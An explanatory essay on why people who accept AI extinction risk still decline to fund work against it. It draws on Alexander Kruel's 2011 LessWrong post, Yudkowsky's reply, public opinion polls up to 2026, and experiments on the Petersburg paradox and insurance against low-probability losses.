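# Why people decline to fund AI risk work on expected-value grounds, and whether model uncertainty justifies them

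## The expected-value argument and three ways of refusing it

Some researchers believe that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, for example if people built systems more capable than themselves and lost control of them. AI risk work is the research, policy work and advocacy meant to make such a catastrophe less likely. Its supporters have often argued for funding it on expected-value grounds. They say that the work may well fail, but so much is at stake that even a small chance of success is worth a great deal of money. Many people accept each step of this argument and still decline to fund the work. Advocates and critics have argued since about 2010 about why these people decline and whether they are right to.

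### The argument as a multiplication

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 1-in-100 chance of winning 500 dollars has an expected value of 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 0 = 5 dollars. Someone who goes by expected value will pay up to 5 dollars for the ticket, even though it has a 99% chance of winning nothing.

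The expected-value argument for AI risk work has the same form, with lives in place of the prize:

expected lives saved = lives at stake × fall in the probability of extinction that the money buys

For example, suppose that 1 billion dollars of AI risk work would cut the probability of human extinction by 0.1 percentage point, or one chance in 1,000, and that the effect is proportional to the spending. A donation of 1,000 dollars is a millionth of the total, so it has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. Since about 8 billion people are alive, the donation saves 8 lives in expectation, at 125 dollars each.

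Every input here except the world's population is an assumption, but the argument still has an obvious appeal. If a good health charity saved a life for 5,000 dollars (another assumption), the AI donation would do forty times as much good as the same donation to the charity. The two would do equal good only if the 0.1 point were forty times too high. This calculation counts only people alive now. Some philosophers also count everyone who could live in later centuries, which makes the advantage astronomical.

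A donor has to believe more than this multiplication before giving to a particular organisation. *Other Existential Risks*, a critical post from 2010, interpreted the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) as making two claims. The first was that promoting research on "friendly" AI, opposing unsafe AI and encouraging rational thought was the best way for an organisation of its means to prevent a global catastrophe. The second was that donating to the institute was the most cost-effective way to reduce such risks. A reader could accept that AI might destroy the world and still reject both claims.

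### Which probability, and how well known

The 1,000-dollar example does not depend on the baseline risk, which is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody does anything more to prevent it. The billion dollars could lower that risk from 10 per cent to 9.9, or from 50 per cent to 49.9. The difference-making probability is the probability that a given donation, programme or policy prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. It is one in 1,000 for the whole programme and one in a billion for the single donation. It can never exceed the baseline risk but can be far smaller, so a person can consistently think that AI is quite likely to kill everyone and that her own 1,000 dollars will almost certainly make no difference. People who call "the probability" tiny could mean either one.

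The donor may also have model uncertainty about the 0.1 point, meaning doubt about whether the reasoning or model that produced it is sound. If she gives the reasoning an even chance of being sound, and thinks the money achieves nothing if it is not, her expected 8 lives become 4. If she gives it one chance in 100, they become 0.08, the expected cost of saving a life rises to 12,500 dollars, and the health charity becomes the better choice. She might also fear that AI risk work based on a bad model would do harm, say by speeding up the technology. If the programme has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 point and a 40 per cent chance of adding 0.15 point, its expected effect on the risk is zero. How much model uncertainty should affect her decision therefore depends on both how likely the model is to be wrong and what she expects to happen if it is.

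Small estimates are especially vulnerable to this kind of error. In a discussion under *Probabilities might be off by one percentage point*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the post's author considered an estimate of 0.001 per cent for the chance that lightning would strike a person that day. Someone who accepted that estimate and would pay 25 dollars to avoid each one-in-a-million chance of death should spend 250 dollars on lightning protection before going out. The author thought the true chance could be a few orders of magnitude lower, given the place and the weather, so an error of less than a thousandth of a percentage point could lead to an absurd purchase.

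Ambiguity means that the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Suppose the donor can only defend an estimate of between 0 and 0.2 points. Her 1,000 dollars then saves between 0 and 16 lives in expectation. If she weights every value in the range equally, the average is again 8, and a strict follower of expected value makes the same choice as before. A donor with ambiguity aversion, a preference for options whose probabilities are known, gives to the health charity instead.

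Averages over wide ranges can also behave badly. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, ran into this when it tried to formalise the comparison of very different and very uncertain giving opportunities. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* works with medians in place of means, because distributions with extremely fat tails gave unrealistically high means. An expected value is a mean, and a few extreme possibilities can supply nearly all of it. (The piece carries its own warning that the model may be badly flawed.)

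### The 2011 post

On 2 July 2011, a user called XiXiDu posted *People neglect small probability events* on LessWrong, a rationality forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. In *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, Gyrodiot (2020) identifies him as Alexander Kruel, who also interviewed a range of people about AI and its dangers between 2011 and 2013. Kruel's post (2011) raised the question of why people decline to fund AI risk work. He observed that they often do not doubt that human-level AI is possible, but would sooner question their own grasp of rationality than give five dollars to a charity because a calculation required it.

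His evidence was an experiment in which people's bids for a coin-tossing game stopped responding to prizes with a probability below 1 in 16, a remark from GiveWell's interview with the Singularity Institute, and the mathematician John Baez's reasons for not donating. In the comments he added more names, including the economist Robin Hanson and the novelist Greg Egan. This is little evidence for a claim about most people. Hanson also didn't fit the description, because, as a commenter pointed out, he had argued that the probability was low, which amounts to rejecting a premise of the argument.

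Kruel gives three explanations in his post and shifts between them, sometimes within a paragraph. The one in his title is that people instinctively treat any probability below some threshold as zero, whatever the stakes. Kruel included himself, and admitted in the comments that his only reason for ignoring small probabilities was intuition.

Yet people do not ignore all small probabilities. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) opens with Americans who gave up flying and bought gas masks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and quotes the finding that people strongly overweight small probabilities when the outcome is rich in emotion. If instinct explains the refusal to fund AI risk work, then extinction by AI must not frighten people. One of Kruel's commenters offered a possible reason. He said the end of the world did not bother him much, since everyone would die with him and nobody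 would be left to mourn. He found the loss of half the Earth's population a lot scarier.

Another explanation is that people want evidence first. Kruel noted that many would not follow the reasoning without further support for what he called "the strong claims and request for money". Such refusals are still common. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to call for urgent investigation. A commenter under *The basic argument for AI safety* rejected the starting estimate of 1 per cent. He argued that any given decade, out of all possible decades, has far less than a 1 per cent chance of being the one in which superhuman AI arrives, so raising the estimate to 1 per cent takes evidence, and he saw little or none in current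 language models. He may have misjudged the models, but progress in AI could in principle answer his objection.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that critics who expected their company's work to destroy the world had no standard argument they could respond to. The three have an obvious interest in the matter. When someone else reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected to what they saw as its insistence that only empirical evidence would count.

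The remaining explanation is vagueness. Kruel suggested that when people say advanced AI is far off, they often mean that nobody knows enough to predict anything about it, and that the threat is too vague to compete with climate change, war or engineered pathogens. One commenter added that no one can rerun history to count how often machines wipe out civilisation, or run a betting market on extinction, since nobody would be left to collect if it happened. Another replied that "we don't know with very much confidence" describes the spread of an estimate and doesn't change its mean. That reply works for someone who already has a mean, but people who find the threat too vague are usually denying that anyone has one worth using.

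One commenter, who also put the risk at 5 per cent or more, instead saw this vagueness as a reason to fund research. He found AI much harder to understand than other dangers, and he thought that lack of understanding was dangerous in itself.

A few people in the thread disputed the stakes rather than the probabilities. Perplexed argued that the mathematics works for small probabilities, but that each additional life saved adds less value, just as a second million dollars is worth less than the first. Another commenter replied that if a life is worth the same whoever saves it, saving two lives can hardly be worth much less than twice as much as saving one, unless the value of an additional life happens to change sharply at the world's present population size. In the 1,000-dollar example, the health charity has the higher expected value only if saving everyone on Earth is worth less than a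 fortieth as much as saving 8 billion people separately.

### Yudkowsky's advice to advocates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Kruel that he kept telling its people never to answer "AI risks are small" with "but a small probability is still worth addressing", partly because people neglect small probabilities. He added that the answer looks like an attempt to shut down debate over the probability, and that people tend to say such things when defending a weak argument, which listeners may sense. He thought existential risks from AI were at least 5 per cent, and that advocates should directly and aggressively dispute claims that they were lower. In another online discussion he put the odds above 10 per cent, and wrote that if they were under 1 per cent he would set AI aside until people had dealt with more realistic dangers.

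His old institute still gives much the same advice. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) urges people to state their actual beliefs about AI loudly and often. It argues that listeners pick up social cues and will treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it.

Yudkowsky's reply only partly answers Kruel, because the 5 per cent is a baseline risk. Suppose the billion dollars removes a hundredth of whatever risk exists. The programme then lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points if the baseline is 10 per cent, as in the example, and by 0.01 points if it is 1 per cent. The higher baseline raises the donor's own chance of making the difference from one in ten billion to one in a billion. That makes the donation's expected value ten times as high, but someone who ignores tiny probabilities by instinct will ignore both chances. The reply can win over people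 who thought the danger itself remote, but not people who thought their contribution would be too small to matter.

### Causes and justifications

Psychologists and survey researchers can study why people are reluctant to give, but their findings don't settle whether the reluctance is justified. A donor may throw away a letter from an AI charity because one-in-a-billion chances bore him. That is a poor reason, but if the charity is also incompetent, there was a good reason not to give. Another donor may sensibly ask for a record of past success, which no group could have built because the catastrophe it hopes to prevent has never come close to happening. If the work is in fact useful, a respectable habit has led her to the wrong decision.

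Kruel said he had only intuition to go on, but he also made a real argument when he compared working on AI risk at the time to trying to stop global warming in the sixteenth century. A sixteenth-century campaigner would have been right about the danger but would have had no idea what to do, so his probability of making a difference would have been close to zero however high the baseline risk. Whether the comparison fitted AI in 2011, or fits it now, is open to dispute, but it is a better reason than intuition. Another commenter in the thread defended maximising expected value against Baez and gave his money to VillageReach, a global health charity. An instinctive dismissal of small probabilities does not obviously explain his choice.

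### What would change the reluctant donor's mind

The three explanations lead to different predictions, so they can be tested. If tiny probabilities put people off, those who raise their estimates should start to give money, or at least support public spending. If people are waiting for evidence that the work succeeds, they should respond to track records, such as a technique that demonstrably made a system safer or a policy that stopped a dangerous release, rather than to higher estimates of the danger. If the risk seems too vague to them, a concrete account of how the catastrophe would unfold should help even if their probability estimates stay the same.

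In practice the tests overlap. A good track record provides evidence and also raises the chance that a donation will make a difference, so a donor who gives after seeing one might have been waiting for better evidence or better odds. A vivid scenario may make people judge the catastrophe more likely, although each added detail makes the story less probable. Raising the baseline risk in an experiment from 1 per cent to 10 does not test whether people ignore tiny chances of making a difference. The most informative comparisons vary either the stated chance of success or the strength of the evidence for it, and hold the other fixed.

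## What people say about AI risk and what gets paid for

Kruel took his examples from a small circle of bloggers, scientists and forum users. People outside that circle seem much more willing to accept the danger. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a new organisation that studies public opinion and campaigns for regulation (*Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, 2023). According to the Benton Institute's summary, which has the same title, 70 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

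Concern about AI risk doesn't imply willingness to pay to reduce it. Someone can believe the risk is real without thinking it deserves priority, call it a priority without wanting taxes spent on it, or want taxes spent on it without ever donating. Most of the polling is about the danger and its urgency, and very little is about money.

### Is the risk real?

Recent polls give very different answers to this question. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* summarises a YouGov survey from the end of 2024. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discusses a poll by The Argument, the magazine where he is director of political data. Two more polls date from September 2026, when several current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were publicly warning that AI could kill everyone. The research firm Public First conducted one for Politico,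 and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives its figures. The other is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Nov–Dec 2024 (MarketingProfs) | 1,110 US adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 (Jain) | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
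| Politico/Public First, Sept 2026 (The Blaze) | 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, Sept 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

Much of the spread probably comes from the wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it but would not call it likely. Respondents also may not use "likely" as a forecaster would. Still, more than a quarter of voters call extinction likely, so it is hard to argue that the public as a whole regards the baseline risk as tiny.

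Concern about human survival also covers people misusing AI, as well as machines escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Some of the 73 per cent who are concerned may therefore have little interest in research on keeping AI systems under control, which the Singularity Institute was asking people to fund.

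YouGov has asked Americans much the same question several times, so its results show a rough trend. In 2023, 18 per cent were very concerned and 28 per cent somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov first asked this after mentioning a proposed pause in AI research and fears of "profound risks", but the results hardly changed when it dropped that introduction. By the end of 2024, the total who were concerned had fallen from 46 to 36 per cent. YouGov (2025) then reported that concern had risen again since March of that year. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the latest figures as 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives, compared with 42 and 45 per cent in 2023.

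AI systems improved throughout this period, but concern fell before it rose, and conservatives' concern is about where it started. Most people evidently don't revise their views each time the technology advances. Politics may explain part of the pattern. Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, surveyed 11 new people a day from April 2024 and found that Republicans' support for developing AI overtook Democrats' in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

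### Should it be a priority?

The 70 per cent in the 2023 poll agreed with a one-sentence statement that called for making the danger of extinction by AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave nuclear war and pandemics as examples of those risks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published the statement that May with the signatures of hundreds of researchers and executives. Other surveys found less agreement. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports 59 per cent agreement among Americans. Public First found 48 per cent agreement in Britain. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which about 40 per cent agreed.

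Kestin and Soares also asked an audience at Harvard in March 2026 whether they agreed with the sentence, and 93 per cent said yes before the event started. The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares, the president of MIRI, co-wrote. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the general public's opinion has changed since 2023.

The sentence is also easy to agree with, because the word "alongside" lets people support it without ranking AI above pandemics, nuclear war or anything else. Polls that allow a comparison show AI ranking below other concerns. In a 2023 YouGov poll, AI came fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, by the share of respondents at least somewhat concerned about each. AI Impacts, a research group, reviewed early polls and found that fewer than 1 per cent of people named AI as the most important political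 issue.

In the poll Jain discussed, 6 per cent of voters put AI among their top two issues. He also reports that 25 per cent of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Since 27 per cent thought extinction likely, only about 2 per cent of all voters thought so and ranked AI in their top two. That is about 7 per cent of those who expect extinction, compared with 5 to 6 per cent of everyone else (4 points out of 73). These figures are rough because of rounding, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats AI as a leading issue.

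This result is some evidence against Yudkowsky's advice to argue for a higher probability, since these voters already assign one, but it doesn't refute him. The voters may expect extinction centuries from now, or may have ticked "likely" without much thought, and people persuaded by a careful argument might behave differently. Still, if people held back only because they thought the catastrophe improbable, those who think it likely should differ from the rest far more than they do.

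Rethink Priorities examined why people disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. The most common reason was that other priorities mattered more. The second, given by 23.4 per cent, was that AI would not cause extinction. Others thought that AI was not a threat yet, and 8.8 per cent said it would remain under human control. Some of those who flatly denied the possibility of extinction may have been rounding a small probability down to zero, as Kruel would expect. People who cited other priorities were comparing AI with something else they cared about, as an expected-value argument also requires.

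### Should the government act, and spend?

Americans strongly favour rules on AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June online survey of 1,007 likely voters. They preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI to no regulation by 78 to 8 per cent, and compulsory government review to voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent. About two-thirds of voters in each party would authorise a federal office to test AI systems. The institute campaigns for such policies and recruited its respondents from opt-in panels, but it did present most of the proposals alongside an alternative and the best objection to them.

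Support for a policy depends a good deal on the alternative. Americans preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66 to 21. Support for banning local data centres was 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre without safety rules, and 38 per cent when it was one with them. The first comparison in each pair, seen alone, makes Americans look much keener on bans than they are. If changing the alternative can move support by 19 points, adding a price might move it too.

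Other polls have asked about a different kind of trade-off. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down, and 9 per cent opposed them. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults from the same month. In that poll, 73 per cent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23 per cent said the opposite.

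These questions do force a choice, but many respondents give up little in making it. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults in which 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. Someone who already wants AI to slow down gives up nothing by accepting safety standards that slow it down. We cannot tell from that person's answer whether they would accept higher taxes or a smaller hospital budget for the same purpose.

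None of these polls mentions a sum of money. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones suggests that spending 5 per cent of GDP a year on the danger could be justified. He compares this with the roughly 4 per cent of GDP that the United States in effect gave up in lost economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic. Five per cent of GDP is a little under 5,000 dollars a year for each American, and a voter who supports a testing office might well object strongly to spending that much.

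Budgets would also be an imperfect guide to public opinion. Legislators decide what a government testing body receives, and a single rich foundation can give more than many thousands of small donors. Total funding could therefore be large even if the public gives nothing, or small even if people would happily pay when a government asked.

### Would you pay yourself?

Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, came closest to asking this. They surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023 and concluded that people would consider donating personally to organisations that work on existential risk from AI. Respondents did not have to commit to donating, choose an amount, or say what they would go without.

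Economists also usually find that people say they would pay more than they actually do, since a generous answer costs nothing and makes a good impression. A better test would give each respondent 20 dollars and let her keep it, send it to a health charity or send it to a named group working on AI risk. Researchers could vary what they told her about the group's chance of success. If she kept the money after saying she would consider donating, that would suggest her survey answer was only polite.

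### Reasons to hold back that don't involve small probabilities

Many people who worry about AI may not think about it very often. Jain suggested that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see its effects in their own lives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Extinction was the weakest theme for mobilising them in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential. Someone may believe a warning about extinction and still give her time and money to the local school.

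Others may be free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that other people paid for. The 1,000-dollar example shows why this is tempting. Suppose again that 1 billion dollars lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage point, and consider a woman who counts only her own life. American policymakers value a life at around 10 million dollars, so the programme is worth 0.001 × 10 million = 10,000 dollars to her. If a tax split the bill equally among about 340 million Americans, she would pay about 3 dollars, so she should vote for it.

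But suppose a charity asks her for 1,000 dollars. Her donation lowers her own chance of dying by one in a billion, which is worth one cent to her. She can therefore want the government to fund AI risk work but refuse to fund it herself, without ignoring any probability or doubting any estimate. This is free riding, and it does not explain why a donor would refuse if she cares about all 8 lives that her money is expected to save.

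Distrust is widespread too. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that, in the Pew survey, 67 per cent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent distrusted companies. People still want rules, and in the 2023 poll they supported a federal agency by more than three to one. These questions do not cover the research groups and charities that would receive donations. Someone who distrusted those groups would have a good expected-value reason not to donate.

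Finally, people may think AI companies should pay. The mandatory standards that Americans favour would place much of the cost on AI developers, and 54 per cent of respondents to a February poll by YouGov (2026) said companies were investing too much in AI, so they may think the companies have the money. Charles Jones has suggested that a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, could pay for safety research (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Someone who believes that whoever creates a danger should pay to remove it may refuse a charity's appeal however likely the work is to succeed.

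### What there is to explain

Most Americans do not reject the risk, and many agree in the abstract that it should be a priority, but they are reluctant to favour it when it competes with other political issues. The polls do not show whether they would also oppose public spending on AI risk if told the cost, or whether they would fund the work but not through the organisations now asking for money.

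When a voter calls extinction likely but ranks it below her other concerns, an instinct to ignore tiny probabilities cannot be the reason, unless she is ignoring her own tiny chance of making a difference. None of these pollsters asked about that chance.

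## Do people ignore small probabilities? The coin-toss and insurance experiments

The polls don't show whether people ignore a chance because it is tiny. Experiments with coin games and insurance test this more directly, because the experimenter tells people the probability and then observes what they pay. Kruel's main evidence in 2011 was one such experiment, on a coin game that mathematicians have argued about for three centuries.

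### The Petersburg gamble

Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if it happens on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling with each further toss. Paul has a 1/2 chance of one ducat, a 1/4 chance of two and a 1/8 chance of four, so every possible length of the game adds half a ducat to its expected value:

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + 1/16 × 8 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

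The sum grows without limit, so someone who goes by expected value should pay any price to play, even though half the time he would win only one ducat. The mathematician Nicholas Bernoulli posed the problem in a 1713 letter, using a die, and Gabriel Cramer later replaced the die with a coin. Cramer remarked that no sensible person would pay 20 ducats to play.

*Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer, 2010) recounts the history and tests Nicholas Bernoulli's own answer, that some outcomes are "morally impossible", meaning possible but so improbable that a sensible person ignores them. Nicholas got the idea from his uncle James, who wanted magistrates to set how much certainty a judge needs, perhaps 99/100 or 999/1,000. In the coin game, Nicholas proposed treating every probability of 1/64 or less as zero. That leaves five terms of half a ducat each, so the game is worth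 2.50 ducats.

He admitted that he could not defend an exact boundary, because there is hardly more reason to treat 1/100 as zero than 1/99. The naturalist Buffon set the boundary at 1/10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which he thought nothing to worry about. Nicholas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli preferred 1/100,000.

Daniel also had a different solution, which economists adopted and which doesn't require people to ignore any probability. He argued that an extra ducat matters less to people the more they already have, so he measured the value of wealth by its logarithm. By his formula, the game is worth 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing and about 6 to someone who owns 1,000.

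### What students bid

Neugebauer varied a cap on the largest prize. If people ignore improbable outcomes, raising the cap beyond some point should not raise their bids. In 2007 he ran auctions in lectures at the University of Hannover, where 137 economics students bid their own money. The highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and played the game for real, with balls drawn from a bag instead of a coin. The cap was 250, 1,000 or 10,000 euros, and one group had no cap. Raising the cap from 250 to 10,000 euros increases the game's expected value from about 5 euros to about 7.60, but the median bid in every group was between 1.50 and 2.01 euros, and the differences were not statistically significant.

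To find out where bids stop rising, colleagues of his ran auctions with lower caps for 232 economics students in Granada.

| Largest prize (euros) | Chance of winning it | Expected value | Median bid | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 in 16 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| 32 | 1 in 32 | 3.50 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
| 64 | 1 in 64 | 4.00 | 1.50 | 2.09 |
| 128 | 1 in 128 | 4.50 | 1.94 | 2.16 |
| 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 2.12 |

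Bids rose when the cap went from 16 to 32 euros and barely changed at higher caps. A survey of 361 people, most of them students eating at the Hannover campus restaurant, showed a similar pattern. The median person said they would pay 1 euro with a cap of 10 euros, 2 euros with a cap of 16, and 3 euros with every cap from 32 to 1,000. These answers were a poor guide to what people would actually pay, however. When the researchers offered the game for 5 euros, only 19 of the 99 people who had said it was worth that much bought it.

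Neugebauer concludes that people consider a 1-in-32 chance but neglect anything smaller, which in a coin game means 1 in 64 and below. Hanson and Kruel both quoted a passage from his introduction that also mentions 1 in 16, which makes the cut-off look higher than it is. The students bid more for the 32-euro version than for the 16-euro version, so they must have given some weight to the 1-in-32 prize.

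The bids are a rough measure. Neugebauer set aside an earlier auction with 115 first-year students because the median bids fell below one euro, the game's minimum payout. Many of those students had evidently misunderstood the game or were hoping for a bargain. In contrast, nine MBA students in Rome bid a median of 6 euros for a version capped at 100 euros, more than its expected value of about 4.28 euros.

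### Other reasons for the flat bids

A strict cut-off also doesn't fit the Granada bids. In the 32-euro version, five tails in a row win 32 euros, and this 1-in-32 chance adds 1 euro to the expected value. In the 64-euro version, the same five tails lead to one more toss, for 32 or 64 euros, each with a chance of 1 in 64. Someone who counts 1-in-32 chances but treats 1-in-64 chances as zero would value the first version at 3.50 euros and the second at 2.50, so her bid should fall, but bids stayed about the same. Neugebauer suggests that people may lump the improbable outcomes together, as though they all paid 32 euros. In that case the students noticed the chance of a big win but stopped caring how big it was. A donor who thought this way about AI would accept that there is a small chance of disaster, but would hardly care whether it killed a million people or 8 billion.

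In *Ignoring Small Chances*, Hanson doubted that risk aversion or a general neglect of chances below 5 per cent could account for the results. He suspected instead that people limit how many possibilities they consider at once, which he thought was a bad sign for efforts to reduce existential risk. People who ignore chances below a cut-off would pay nothing for a gamble whose only prize is improbable, but people who merely limit how many possibilities they consider might pay quite a lot.

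Hanson may have dismissed risk aversion too quickly. A student who applies Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm only to her winnings, leaving out the money she already has, will value the uncapped game at 2 euros and the version capped at 32 euros at 1.96. Her bids for the two will be almost the same, even though she has not ignored the small probabilities. This explanation works only if people judge small gambles in isolation. If she includes 1,000 euros of savings, the two values are about 6 and 3.50 euros. The explanation also doesn't account for the jump in bids between the 16-euro and 32-euro versions, whose values differ by only 4 cents under the formula.

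Others may dislike losing. Neugebauer mentions that Lola Lopes proposed that people refuse to pay a fee if they are too likely to win back less than they paid. A player who pays 2 euros for the original game has a 1/2 chance of losing money, and one who pays slightly more has a 3/4 chance. If people accept at most an even chance of loss, they will bid up to 2 euros, however large the top prize is.

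A commenter under Hanson's post doubted that the students expected anyone to pay the large prizes. Neugebauer had shown them a bag with a large amount of money in it, but the commenter said this would only have made him wonder what the experimenters knew that he didn't. This is a case of model uncertainty, because the description of the game might be false even though the odds of a fair coin are certain. Such doubt could explain why students cared little whether the cap was 1,000 or 10,000 euros. It explains the Granada results poorly, because bids there levelled off at prizes that a lecturer could easily pay.

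*On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries* (Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt, 2008) provides a better test. The researchers offered 30 students in Magdeburg nine bets, and later made one of each student's choices binding. A bet with at most N tosses paid 2 euros if the first heads came on the first toss, 4 if it came on the second, and so on, doubling each time. It paid nothing if no heads appeared. Each bet had an expected value of N euros and a price 25 cents lower, so someone maximizing expected value would accept all nine. The share of students who accepted fell steadily, from 87 per cent for one toss to 53 per cent for five, 43 per cent for six and 17 per cent for nine.

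Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 32 should accept the five-toss bet and refuse the six-toss bet, because the sixth toss raises the price by a euro and adds only a chance she ignores. Yet acceptance dropped by only 10 percentage points between those two bets, or about 3 of the 30 students, and it dropped by more between some of the others. The students' choices give little support to Lopes's rule either. Eighty per cent accepted the three-toss bet, which has a 5/8 chance of losing money. Only 20 per cent accepted the eight-toss bet, fewer than accepted the five-toss bet, although its chance of a profit is slightly higher (25 per cent rather than 22). The students may have minded the size of the possible loss more than its probability.

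In a later experiment, 15 students at a German university faced the same bets with gains and losses swapped. For a bet with at most N tosses, they received N euros, then paid back 2 euros if heads came on the first toss, 4 if it came on the second, and so on up to 512. The students refused more often as the maximum number of tosses rose. Someone who ignored chances below 1 in 32 should have liked the long bets best, since they would receive 9 euros for the nine-toss bet and count only 5 euros of expected loss. Fifty other students, who played for waiting time instead of money, behaved much the same way. The samples are small, but the results are the opposite of what a general habit of ignoring improbable outcomes would produce.

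Hayden and Platt found in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* that a cap affected bids only weakly. Neugebauer reports that people in that study bid more per game when they could play many times. Baez, quoted in Kruel's *People neglect small probability events*, gave a similar reason for not donating. He said averages matter when you make the same small bet over and over, but that it may be wise to be risk averse when the stakes are high and you cannot repeat the bet. A person can hold that view without treating any chance as zero.

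### Paying to avoid a loss

A donation to AI risk work is meant to prevent a disaster, so insurance is a closer comparison than a game with prizes. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for cover against losing 4 dollars, at probabilities from 1 to 90 per cent. The average bid was near the expected loss except at 1 per cent, where the expected loss was 4 cents but some people bid nothing and others bid far more. When the researchers raised the loss to 40 dollars and kept the probability at 1 per cent, bids split in a similar way, and the split persisted over 50 rounds.

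Homeowners and other insurance customers seem to divide in the same way. *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets* (2010), a review, concludes that people generally show either surprisingly little interest in catastrophe insurance or "bizarre enthusiasm for it". Kruel's description fits the first group but not the second, which overreacts to the probabilities that the first ignores.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an insurance experiment with large sums at stake, in which vague odds reduced this neglect. When the probabilities were known, many people paid nothing and many others paid surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers made the probabilities ambiguous, fewer people paid nothing and the rest offered more. Ambiguity need not attract donations to AI risk work in the same way, because an insurance policy removes the ambiguous loss, whereas a donor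 usually cannot tell how much protection the money will buy. Someone averse to ambiguity can therefore want insurance against a vague danger and still refuse to donate.

Experience also affects whether people ignore small probabilities. Neugebauer cites experiments by Ralph Hertwig and collaborators (2004) in which people learned about gambles by experience, and those who had not seen a rare event did not bet on it. Someone who samples a gamble 15 times has an 86 per cent chance of never seeing an outcome with a 1-in-100 probability. Nobody has seen human extinction, so people who judge by experience will give it little weight even if they can repeat a forecaster's estimate.

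### When small chances loom large

People who read the odds, rather than learning them by experience, often give small chances too much weight. The American Economic Association describes experiments in which people treated improbable outcomes as likelier than they were, even though they had been told the exact probabilities. It also says that people buy lottery tickets and bet on outsiders at the racetrack more often than they would if they weighted small chances correctly. The popularity of lotteries supports Hanson's explanation over the cut-off, because buyers have one prize to imagine and pay for a chance far below 1 in 64.

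Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice, allows for both errors. In this account, people first simplify a gamble, sometimes discarding extremely unlikely outcomes, and then give too much weight to the small probabilities that remain. They may therefore ignore a 1 per cent chance or overweight it, depending on whether they discard it in the first step. This would produce a split like the one among McClelland's bidders, though the theory can't be used to predict which people will make which error.

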